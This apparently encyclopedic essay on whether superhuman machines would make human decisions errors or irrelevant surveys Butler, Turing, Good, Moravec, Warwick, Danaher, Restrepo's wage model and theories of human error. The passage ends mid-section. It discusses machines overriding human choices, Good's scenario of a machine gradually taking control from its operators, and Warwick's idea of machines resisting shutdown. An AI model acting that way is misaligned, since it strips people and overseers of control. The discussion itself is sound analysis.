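# Human obsolescence: whether machines that surpass us would treat human decisions as error or as irrelevant

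## What the scenario claims and where it comes from

Human obsolescence is a scenario in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Machines surpass people in intelligence and power, and human decisions stop mattering, either because the machines treat them as mistakes or because nothing depends on them any more. Most versions involve superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People could lose their agency, the ability to make choices that change what happens, while staying alive, healthy and even rich. This distinguishes the scenario from the better-known one in which machines kill everybody.

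*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments posted on the forum Less Wrong, quotes a 1966 scenario by a writer named Cade, in which a nation builds a machine with superhuman thinking ability. Because the machine is expensive, the government wants full use of it and lets it make major decisions of national policy. Politicians can restrict its data, which makes its decisions worse, or restrict nothing and in effect surrender the country to its judgement. Cade thought that a nation led this way would quickly rise above the others, which would then have to install "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to the nations that already had.

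Suppose one human finance minister stays in office in such a country. She moves a tenth of the health money in the machine's budget to schools. The system might mark her change as a deviation from its estimate of the best split and reverse it. Or her change might go into a ledger that no longer controls payments, so there is nothing to reverse. Either way, the schools get what the machine had assigned to them.

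### The argument

The reasoning behind such cases has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines come to surpass people at making decisions.
2. The machines hold the power to act on their own judgement.
3. The machines, or the institutions that run them, treat human decisions either as deviations to correct or as inputs not worth weighing.
4. Human choices therefore stop shaping outcomes.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. If machines run most of what matters, and human decisions make no difference to what the machines do, then human decisions make little difference to anything large. Getting from premise 1 to the other two is harder. Chess programs beat every grandmaster and have no power over anyone. A hospital can buy software that reads scans better than its radiologists do and still leave the diagnosis to the radiologists. So premise 2 needs its own explanation of why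 people would give machines power, or fail to stop them from taking it, such as Cade's rivalry between nations.

Premise 3 doesn't follow from superior skill either. A decision is good only relative to some goal, and a very capable machine could have the goal of carrying out what people choose. Researchers call the work of making a system pursue what its makers or users intend *alignment*. A well-aligned machine could let the finance minister's change go through even if it had a better budget and the power to impose it. Whether it does depends on which of her intentions it serves. She intends the country to prosper, and she also intends her budget to stand. Where the two conflict, a system that serves the first will override her budget, and its makers could still call it aligned.

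Because premise 3 mentions institutions, the argument does not require machines to have any view of people. Once software makes a human signature dispensable, a ministry, a bank or an army can drop it from a procedure to save time.

The conclusion can be true to different degrees, since people who no longer affect war, money or law might still decide whom to marry and where to live. It is also purely descriptive. People who accept all four lines of the argument still disagree about the separate question of whether the outcome would be a loss or a legitimate succession.

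### Error and irrelevance

Premise 3 covers two attitudes that have little in common except their effect on the schools budget. Treating a decision as an error means judging that it falls short of a standard. This takes continuing attention, because the system has to observe what people decide, estimate what they should have decided, and act on the difference. Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), which lukeprog includes in the timeline, has an extreme version. Its machines follow a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and in carrying it out they interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise the people who resist. The machines watch people constantly, so nobody in the story is irrelevant to them.

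A system that treats human decisions as irrelevant has no use for information about them, so it needs neither a standard to judge them by nor a way to watch them. The Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of an "intelligence explosion", made a related distinction under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice". It dismissed the robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. It considered it more plausible that AIs would endanger people because people need scarce resources to survive and AIs may have other uses for those resources. Indifference to what people *decide* is a weaker condition than this indifference to whether they live, and it can go together with kindness. For example, the keepers of a nature reserve may look after the animals with great care without ever consulting them about where the fence should run.

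The minister whose budget the machine reverses can still dispute the standard or point to a fact the machine lacked, because some process is examining her decisions, but the minister whose ledger controls nothing has no such recourse, even when she is right. Correction is more intrusive, though, because a system that corrects people has a reason to monitor them and perhaps to change them, while a system that ignores them may leave them alone. It isn't obvious which is worse. Correction could also turn into disregard over time, since a system that has corrected the same official ten thousand times may gain very little from reading her next decision.

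### From Butler to Warwick

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later became known as a novelist. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied Darwin's recent theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines. It described machinery as a new kingdom of life, shaped by usefulness to man as animals and plants are shaped by natural selection. Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off for it. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and above all reproduce them. They would be as badly off without mankind as mankind would be without animals. He conceded that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own, since people were so eager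 to provide them.

The letter then changes direction and calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, adding that if readers think this impossible, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, since he also discusses the courtship of steam engines. But he contributed the idea that machines could succeed us without conquering us. In his account, more people each day spend their lives tending machines, and supremacy passes to the machines as a by-product.

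Butler was also among the first to put the opposing case. In an 1865 letter, *Lucubratio Ebria*, he presented machines as extensions of the human body rather than as a competing species. On that view, a more powerful machine makes a person more powerful, so premise 2 has no basis. He returned to the darker idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), exploring in the chapters called "The Book of the Machines" how groups of different machines might reproduce collectively. If they could, they would depend less on people, which weakens his 1863 reassurance that this dependence would guarantee their kindness.

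Alan Turing, a mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, took the idea from satire and treated it as an engineering prospect. His 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* described how machines might learn from experience. He also expected the change to be fast. Once machine thinking had started, he thought it would "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, partly because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, he said, people would have to expect the machines to take control, in the way *Erewhon* describes. That same year he also considered the case in which machines surpass people without ruling them. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark that humanity would still "feel greatly humbled" even if people could keep the machines in their place, for instance by cutting their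 power whenever it mattered.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, supplied a mechanism for premise 1. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since making human brains by the usual method is easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double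 the cost. His argument requires that each improvement not make the next one so much harder that the better designers gain nothing, and people still dispute whether this holds.

Good is often remembered for calling this machine the last invention that man need ever make. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that most people who quote the sentence omit its closing condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good evidently doubted that people would work out how to control it themselves. He had already written in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which is close to what researchers now mean by alignment.

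By 1970 Good had also explained why the power switch might not help. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, the machine recommends who should operate it and that they be well paid, and it selects older men who don't worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. Each early step is advice a reasonable employer might take, so the passage shows how superior judgement (premise 1) could become power (premise 2) with people's consent at every stage. In the same work Good considered a world in which men had become "redundant and ultimately extinct", and thought such a world would be pointless if the machines were not conscious.

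Good became more pessimistic with age. His 1960s paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover, which is also Cade's argument. Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy of the note.

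Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recast the machines that would succeed us as our descendants. In *Mind Children* (1988), he foresaw a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he defended the rush towards it by arguing that a more competent culture has better odds against plagues and asteroids. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a piece from the 1990s, he predicted that robots would pass through four generations of about a decade each and surpass humanity in mind and body in roughly fifty years. His next book, as The Futurist (1999) reported it, described a long and wealthy retirement for humans, perhaps from 2050, with robots doing all the work and people possibly reduced to something like pets or animals in a nature preserve. Butler had compared humans to horses and dogs 136 years earlier, but Moravec's robots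 would no longer need their animals for anything.

Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, gave the most fatalistic version in *March of the Machines* (1997), where he expected humanity to become "merely an insignificant historical dot". He argued that economic incentives drive automation, that arms races push military systems towards more autonomy, and that neither pressure is easy to resist. He also argued that among machines that modify themselves, those that happen to change towards a "will to survive" are more likely to resist being switched off. On his account, premise 2 could come true without any human or machine having planned it.

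Reviewers were not persuaded. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, answered that computers are expressions of human power, since we use them, not the reverse. Don Braben, in *New Scientist*, complained that a book about superior intelligence had never defined intelligence. The physiologists V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva called machines "man-made human organs", which was Butler's own reply of 1865. Warwick's publisher had also promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, but none arrived. The missed date counts against his forecasting, but much less against his point about competition, which doesn't depend on timing.

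### Premise 1 in late 2026

By October 2026 AI systems match or beat skilled people on many tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. Premise 1 claims more than this, since a decision like the finance minister's includes choosing the goal. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, puts the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds about half the time. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, so the true value could be a good deal higher. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar environments that people can solve, the best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September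 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The gap between those two figures shows how much a score can depend on the set-up around the model. Results on open-ended work are weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both of the agents' results. Two cases are very few, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than the one that did most of that work.

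## What it would mean for people to be obsolete

Something is obsolete for a purpose when nobody needs it for that purpose any more, because something else serves it better or more cheaply. A paper map is obsolete for finding a motorway exit but still useful on a hill without phone signal. So anyone who claims that machines will make people obsolete needs to say for what purpose.

When writers on AI call people obsolete, they tend to mean one of three things: that the economy no longer needs human labour, that governments, firms and armies no longer need human decisions, or that human beings have no value. None of these implies the others. A pensioner does no paid work but can still vote. A conscript does work his army needs but makes none of its decisions. An infant does neither, yet hardly anyone thinks infants are worthless. The obsolescence scenario is mainly about decisions, but much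 of the evidence offered for it is about work, and much of the alarm comes from the idea that people would be worthless.

Some authors also bring extinction into the discussion of obsolescence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025), despite its title, is mostly about existential risk.

### Danaher's four forms

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used. In people it arises from a mismatch between what a person can do and what society wants. One of his examples is the "human computers", people who once did arithmetic for scientific and military research. Their arithmetic never got worse, but digital machines raised the expected performance to a level no person could reach, and after that nobody had a reason to train new ones. A mismatch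 can also start with the person, through illness, injury or age, or with a change in what society values, as for a Catholic priest in a country where the Church is losing influence. Arguments about AI mostly concern obsolescence caused by improving rivals, as with the human computers.

Danaher then distinguishes four forms of obsolescence. A person may actually fall short of the standard or only be thought to, and the failure may cover a narrow range of activities or nearly all of them.

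| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Human computers after digital computers arrived | An older worker whom employers wrongly think incapable of a particular job |
| **General** | A person in a persistent vegetative state | Old people whom society assumes to have nothing left to contribute |

Both narrow forms have happened often, and Danaher finds the perceived-general form plausible. He rejects actual-general obsolescence, which his abstract calls "not a coherent concept". For humans to be obsolete in general, they would have to serve a finite list of purposes and be replaced in all of them. But people keep finding new purposes, with no obvious limit. Some activities are also worth doing for their own sake. Computers have long played chess better than any human, yet people still work at their game, enter tournaments and get a lot of satisfaction from it.

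Danaher says that humans are, strictly speaking, obsolete at chess, but also that obsolescence makes no sense for games. These claims are compatible because they concern different functions. Computers are better at finding the best move, but they can't take the place of someone who wants to play chess.

In the body of the article he is more cautious and rates the actual-general form as uncertain. A catastrophic injury can cause it. A society devoted to work may also create new roles too slowly, leaving some people without a place in practice even though they could have one in principle. People can also fall behind others, even in activities they pursue for their own sake.

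His argument works well against the fear that people will run out of things to do. It is much weaker against the scenario about decisions, which only requires people to become obsolete for a few functions, such as producing food, fighting wars and setting budgets. Finding other things to do would not give a finance minister back her control of the budget.

### Horses and the price of computing

People who expect machines to end the need for human labour often compare workers with horses, as the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief did several times around 1980. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) used the comparison to question the usual measure of labour productivity, output per worker or per hour. If a farm replaces its horses with tractors and its harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse rises until no horses are left. *The Long-Term Impact of Technology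 on Employment and Unemployment* (Leontief, 1983) predicted that the role of humans in production would shrink as the role of farm horses had shrunk before tractors replaced them altogether. Leontief thought past experience was a poor guide because earlier machines had displaced muscle, whereas computers were taking over "the functions of the human nervous system" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

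Tractors made horses obsolete by bringing the value of a horse's work below the cost of keeping the horse. They didn't have to be better than horses at everything to do this.

The usual reply is comparative advantage, which goes back to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Even a machine that is better at everything can't do everything at once, so using it for one job means giving up another. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe the hopeful version, in which an AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants can still gain by trading with humans.

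Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or, through a robot, clean 20 rooms, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The machine is better at both tasks, but it gives up five reports for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only one. If the person cleans and the machine writes, they can trade a room for three reports, and both are better off.

Comparative advantage means that a person does better by trading than in isolation, but it doesn't guarantee that they will earn enough to live on. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work, and machines still replaced most of them.

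Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out how far the reply goes. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means that people know how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing power then grows without bound. For each kind of work ω, the amount done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power spent on that work, and α is the computing power it takes to reproduce one unit of human labour. He also distinguishes *bottleneck* work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows. Energy and food are likely bottlenecks. Crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

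If machines write all the reports and people clean all the rooms, in an economy that can't grow without both, more computing power produces more reports but no more clean rooms. Eventually another report is worth so little, and another clean room so much, that it becomes profitable to use robots for cleaning too. Restrepo points out that this is consistent with Ricardo, whose two-country example requires only one country to specialise. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price.

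The cleaner still has a job. She gets five reports for a room, the best terms in the range, but she can't get more because her customer could use a machine instead. If machine time costs $10 an hour and a machine cleans a room in a twentieth of an hour, 50 cents of computing can replace an hour of her work. Nobody would hire her at 60 cents an hour, and if she asked for 40, employers would compete for her until her pay reached 50. She may find as much work as she wants, at no more than 50 cents an hour. She would also earn more by cleaning than by writing reports, because an hour of her report-writing would save only ten cents of computing.

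In Restrepo's notation her wage is A × CEU, where A is what a unit of computing power earns and CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the computing power needed to reproduce the most computationally demanding work she can do. People in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than this, because at a higher wage automating their work would save money. Fortune (2026) presented this part of the chapter as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo makes a weaker claim, raising only the "possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

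Whether a wage of 50 cents an hour would leave people destitute depends on prices. Restrepo proves that total real wages can't fall below their level in an economy without AGI, as long as computing power and labour are the only scarce inputs. A representative group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so their wages in the AGI economy must be worth at least that much. If 50 cents of computing could reproduce an hour of anybody's work, prices would therefore have to fall until 50 cents bought at least what an average hour's pay used to buy. Because this result applies only to total wages, a surgeon whose pay was high because surgeons were scarce could still lose a great deal.

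The proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to bid against the data centres for them. Restrepo concedes this, but answers that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and returns to land combined would still rise. The second point mainly reassures people who own land. The horse is an example of what can go wrong, because it needed pasture that its owner had other uses for, and it owned nothing itself.

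Labour's *share* of income goes to zero whatever happens to wages, because computing power keeps growing and the computing power of the human workforce does not. Restrepo puts the world's present peak capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so all existing computers together match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. He cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 for computing capacity. Eight billion brains come to about 10^28 at most.

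Restrepo says that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them". He is right by Danaher's definition, since the cleaner is useful and employers use her, but nobody depends on her. Restrepo himself closes by saying that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

### Who disputes the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question several of the assumptions behind these results. The cap on pay holds only if some finite amount of computing can replace every kind of work. They doubt that it can in sport, where audiences pay to see human struggle and achievement. Restrepo would answer that enough computing makes up for any missing human touch, and he asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor. His argument is persuasive for medicine but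 much less so for a marathon, because people don't watch one to see the distance covered efficiently. Some people may therefore escape the cap, though Thompson and colleagues accept that the economy could still grow indefinitely without them.

For the labour share to vanish, computing power must also keep growing, and production must scale up in proportion to labour and computing alone. Scarce materials such as rare earths could prevent production from scaling this way. The commentators report that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although graphics chips kept improving for longer and better algorithms can partly substitute for hardware. They also cite an analysis of computer vision that found human labour would stay cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. This evidence affects when Restrepo's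 world might arrive more than what it would be like.

Their doubts about the benefit to workers are more serious. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing, but today's economy is already partly automated. Workers may now be earning a premium for the tasks that machines can't yet do, and in Restrepo's own account of the transition, wages drop suddenly when a new algorithm takes over the last such task in a trade. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI systems might gain enough political power that workers no longer receive the value of what they produce. In that case the 50 cents would be the most workers could receive, with no guaranteed minimum.

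### Two reasons to welcome obsolescence

Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include decision making, national security and policing, so in his model machines eventually do a good part of the work of governing. They could do it without making the final decisions, as a minister's advisers do. But it matters a lot whether people lose only their jobs or their influence as well, and Danaher's case for welcoming obsolescence fits the loss of jobs much better than the loss of influence.

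Danaher's first reason is that the standards people fail to meet may not be worth meeting. He imagines a fit young man in Nazi Germany, under heavy pressure to serve the regime, and an older man who is freer to refuse because the regime has no use for him. Less extreme societies also impose demands that many people would gladly escape, such as the pressure to be employable. Danaher quotes the eighteenth-century writer Anne-Thérèse de Lambert, who thought old age freed women from "the tyranny of opinion". Even good standards restrict freedom if other people impose them.

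Danaher considers an objection based on the case of Albert, who trains for twenty years to be a surgeon, only for a robot to outperform him soon afterwards. Danaher agrees that this is bad for Albert, but replies that Albert chose from the options his society gave him and grew up in a culture that treats a career as the main route to happiness.

This leads to the second reason, which is that if automation brings large benefits and its main harm is making people feel useless, a culture that stops valuing people for their contribution could keep the benefits and avoid the harm. Danaher draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that activities have goods internal to them, so that a chess player can develop courage and decisiveness whatever chess contributes to the economy. Danaher also thinks losing out to machines might be easier to bear than losing out to other people. When a factory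 closes because its product is obsolete, the workers have grounds for solidarity, whereas firing half of them for poor performance sets them against each other. He is responding to Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who expects rapid advances in human enhancement to leave people anxious about their status and full of regret at having upgraded too early.

This seems a fairly convincing account of life without jobs, provided that somebody pays for people's food. People with influence can help make sure that somebody does. Danaher notes in passing that his first reason assumes a society which treats its obsolete members humanely and "leaves them to their own devices". The Nazi regime did neither, and murdered many disabled people whom it classed as a burden. Unemployed people in a democracy can vote for pensions and go to court when a pension doesn't arrive. If they have lost their influence too,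 they have to hope that whoever holds it stays kind. Restrepo's remedies, a universal income or public ownership of computing power, also depend on someone continuing to enforce them.

The second reason has a similar weakness. People would have to build a culture of obsolescence together, and MacIntyre's theory requires individual lives to make sense within a community's tradition. They could build this culture while they still had influence, but they couldn't be sure of keeping it once that influence was gone.

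In Danaher's favour, most people have very little political influence now, and one voter among fifty million might be glad to be rid of the duty. But voters are protected by acting together, so a loss that each would barely notice could still be disastrous for them all. Danaher himself worried in 2019 that automation would turn people into "moral patients", who receive the benefits of technology without shaping the world. He later answered that people can exercise their agency by mastering games, but the choices they make there affect only the game. *Gradual disempowerment* concerns the slow loss of human influence over the rest of the world, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

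### Being unneeded and being worthless

The cleaner's 50 cents is what an employer saves by hiring her instead of running a machine. It implies that she is worth little only if a person's value lies in being useful, an outlook that Danaher calls the "contributivist" ethos and rejects. Restrepo's phrase about not being missed depends on the same unstated assumption, because a worker is missed in the economic sense only when output falls, whereas a family would miss a child who has never produced anything.

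Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis in 1933, described how people might come to accept the extra premise without anybody arguing for it. His book *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) opens with an essay on *Promethean shame*, named after the Titan who gave fire to mankind. People had once been proud of what they could make, but industry took over so much design and production that they now encountered its products mainly as buyers. Such products were more likely to be "proof of one's own insufficiency", in a passage that Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) quotes. People are ashamed of having been born instead of made. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* explains that they begin to measure their worth by the flawless working of machines, a standard that no human body can meet. A translator who works as fast as translators always have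 can come to think of herself as slow.

In Danaher's terms, this is perceived obsolescence, which can become widespread even where actual obsolescence is narrow. Jason Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects that Anders blames mechanisation for what capitalism does. On that view, the translator feels slow because an agency pays by the word and can buy the words elsewhere. Under other owners, the same software might only shorten her day. Chess partly supports Dawsey. Its players have lived with superior machines for decades without any obvious collapse in self-respect, probably because they compare themselves with one another. Employers constantly compare people with machines, so the shame Anders describes is more likely at work than in games.

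Anders feared that the shame would affect how people treat each other. Once people think of themselves as faulty parts of a technical system, he argued, they may be ready to treat others as raw material or waste. Political Theology connects this with a remark by the political theorist Hannah Arendt, Anders's former wife, that totalitarianism aims at "a system in which men are superfluous". Being unneeded doesn't make anyone worthless, but people who believe it does can act on that belief even if no machine shares it.

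## What makes a human decision an error

A driver leaves the motorway one exit before the one her navigation software recommends. She has made an error if she misread the sign, but not if she wanted to pass the house she grew up in. The software recalculates the route the same way in both cases, because it compares her position with the fastest route and has no information about why she turned. Her turn deviates from the software's standard either way, but in the second case she wasn't trying to meet that standard.

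James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, notes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that people have never agreed on a definition of error, though most accept that it involves a deviation from something. The deviation could be, he writes, from the upright position (for a stumble), what the person meant to do, a route that would have reached the goal, or even the path of righteousness. His own 1990 definition, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, judges error against the person's intention. Someone errs when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome and chance isn't responsible.

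By Reason's definition, the finance minister who moves a tenth of the health money to schools commits no error if the money arrives and does what she wanted it to do. A machine that reverses her change because it differs from the machine's own estimate of the best budget is applying a different standard, one that somebody chose.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Reason classifies errors by the point at which a plan breaks down, and treats violations separately.

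| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Slip** | The plan is sound, but the person does something else | A doctor means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 |
| **Lapse** | The plan is sound, but the person forgets part of it | A nurse gives a dose late |
| **Mistake** | The person carries out the plan, but the plan was inadequate | A junior doctor gives a kidney patient the normal dose, not knowing that such patients need less |
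| **Violation** | The person breaks a rule on purpose | A builder climbs without the required safety equipment |

Slips are a result of skill, since they mostly happen in familiar tasks that people do without thinking. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. He usually drove that route in a single-decker, and he told the inquest that it was not in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

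Slips, lapses and mistakes fall short of something the person wanted, while a violation breaks a rule, often somebody else's. Official statistics tend to combine them. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* attributes 41 of 55 accidents in South Korea to "human failure", which covers both unintended errors and deliberate violations. The minister's transfer looks more like a violation than a mistake, because she knows what the machine's budget contains and departs from it on purpose. Whether that is a fault depends on whether she is obliged to follow the budget.

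### Standards chosen after the event

In December 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. It had left Miami almost two hours late, and the crew had accepted a controller's offer of a different runway. The official investigators found evidence of "hurry" in the cockpit recording. They also noted that one pilot had made a computer entry without checking it or getting his colleague's approval, both of which procedure required. The manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the aircraft turning left, towards the mountains.

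Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002) that none of this explains the crash. The remarks about haste came from more than half an hour of flying, and the investigators, who already knew the outcome, joined them into a story. Dekker argues that anybody who searches the records after an accident will nearly always find a rule that somebody broke or a reading that somebody missed. Crews also depart from procedures on flights that land safely, so a departure can't distinguish the flight that crashed. And a busy crew couldn't necessarily have been expected to notice a reading just because it was on the panel. Dekker wants investigators to ask why each action made sense to the people involved at the time. He treats human error as a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system, and the label "human error" can hide that trouble.

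Reason (2000), in *Human error*, similarly argues that designers and managers create *latent conditions*, such as understaffing or an alarm nobody trusts, which may do no harm for years until somebody's slip coincides with them. British studies of trains that passed a red signal support this. A very large proportion of the cases involved a small number of signals, which suggests that those signals were hard to see rather than that the drivers were careless.

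The record of what people did can be faulty. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on how bad design induces errors, points out that when a device mishandles a user's attempt to correct an entry, its log may show the result as the user's own instruction. A machine that learned the rate of human error from such logs would overestimate it.

Dekker goes too far, though, when he claims that whatever people do makes sense to them at the time. His claim fits mistakes much better than slips. The doctor who wrote 5 milligrams had no reason for writing that dose, and would have been horrified to see it. The Cali crew didn't want to hit a mountain either, so by their own standard something had gone wrong. Dekker's argument is a good reason to continue an inquiry past the person nearest the accident, but not to give up the idea of error.

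### Where the 94% came from

For years American officials and car-industry lobbyists claimed that human error causes 94% of road crashes. The figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page memo by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. Investigators had visited the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, a sample representing about 2.2 million. For each crash they normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, and in the rest the reason was unknown.

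The memo warns that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain and is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Vice explains in *famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* that the driver's share is bound to be high because people are driving, so the last thing to happen before a crash is probably something a person does. Suppose a town builds a slip road too short for joining traffic to get up to speed, and ten drivers a year misjudge a gap and crash. Investigators could put all ten crashes down to the drivers, although a longer slip road would have prevented most of them. In the survey, road design was the critical reason in about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. The survey's investigators also looked at vehicles only from the outside, so they would have missed many mechanical faults.

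The warning soon dropped out of use. FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016) reported that in January 2016 the agency's head, Mark Rosekind, spoke of the promise of autonomous vehicles and called a human mistake the "critical factor" in 94% of *fatal* crashes, although the survey had not been limited to fatal crashes. NHTSA's later policy document, *A Vision for Safety*, called human error the "major factor" in these crashes and argued that automated driving could address their "root cause". Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the separate federal board that investigates transport accidents, called the continued use of the figure "dangerous", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) recounts that the agency removed the figure from its materials within days. Farrah (2025), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, still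 used the same reasoning when he cited "removing opportunities for human error" to Congress on behalf of the autonomous-vehicle industry.

Even if the 94% figure were correct, it would not show that software drives better than people. Once a computer is driving, the last act before most crashes will be the computer's, so the same method would attribute most crashes to the computer. A fair comparison requires crash rates per mile on similar roads. The memo does contain some evidence in automation's favour. Failures to notice things, together with sleep and similar lapses, were the critical reason in about 45% of all the crashes, and a computer doesn't fall asleep or get distracted by a phone, though it can still misread what its cameras show.

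### What designers leave to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why trying to make a system more reliable by removing people often makes the problem worse. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar works, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of trouble in operation. Designers also automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.

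One of these is taking over in an emergency. The process is already behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but skill fades without practice. After years of watching the plant run automatically, an operator who once controlled it smoothly may overshoot and make it oscillate around its target. Operators of manual plants would come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no such preparation. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

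The other task left to people is monitoring. Experiments on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Some companies made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

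Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. He can't repeat its calculations at its speed, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the judgement that the company thought inadequate. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". The computer could use slower methods that he can follow, but this would sacrifice some of the efficiency that justified buying it.

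Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her argument to the whole field of fitting people to machines. They trace the field's attitude to one of its founders, Paul Fitts, who wrote in 1951 of "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". They argue that such comparisons have always taken the machine's strengths as the standard. One of their cases is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that pilots didn't know about and that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training. After two fatal crashes, some people blamed the pilots.

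On this view, the variability that designers try to eliminate also lets people cope with situations the designers never imagined. Reason reports the same of aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control, where timely human adjustments keep the system safe and attract little attention because nothing goes wrong. The argument assumes that machines leave gaps for people to fill. If machines learned to handle the unforeseen as well as people do, operators would lose their leftover tasks and the irony would disappear. Bainbridge expected people always to remain substantially involved, but for reasons that don't require them to outperform machines: automating some tasks would cost too much, and the public wouldn't accept dangerous systems with nobody in them.

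### Bias, noise and the true value

Judgements can also be scored against a standard that everybody accepts in advance. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use a formula from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

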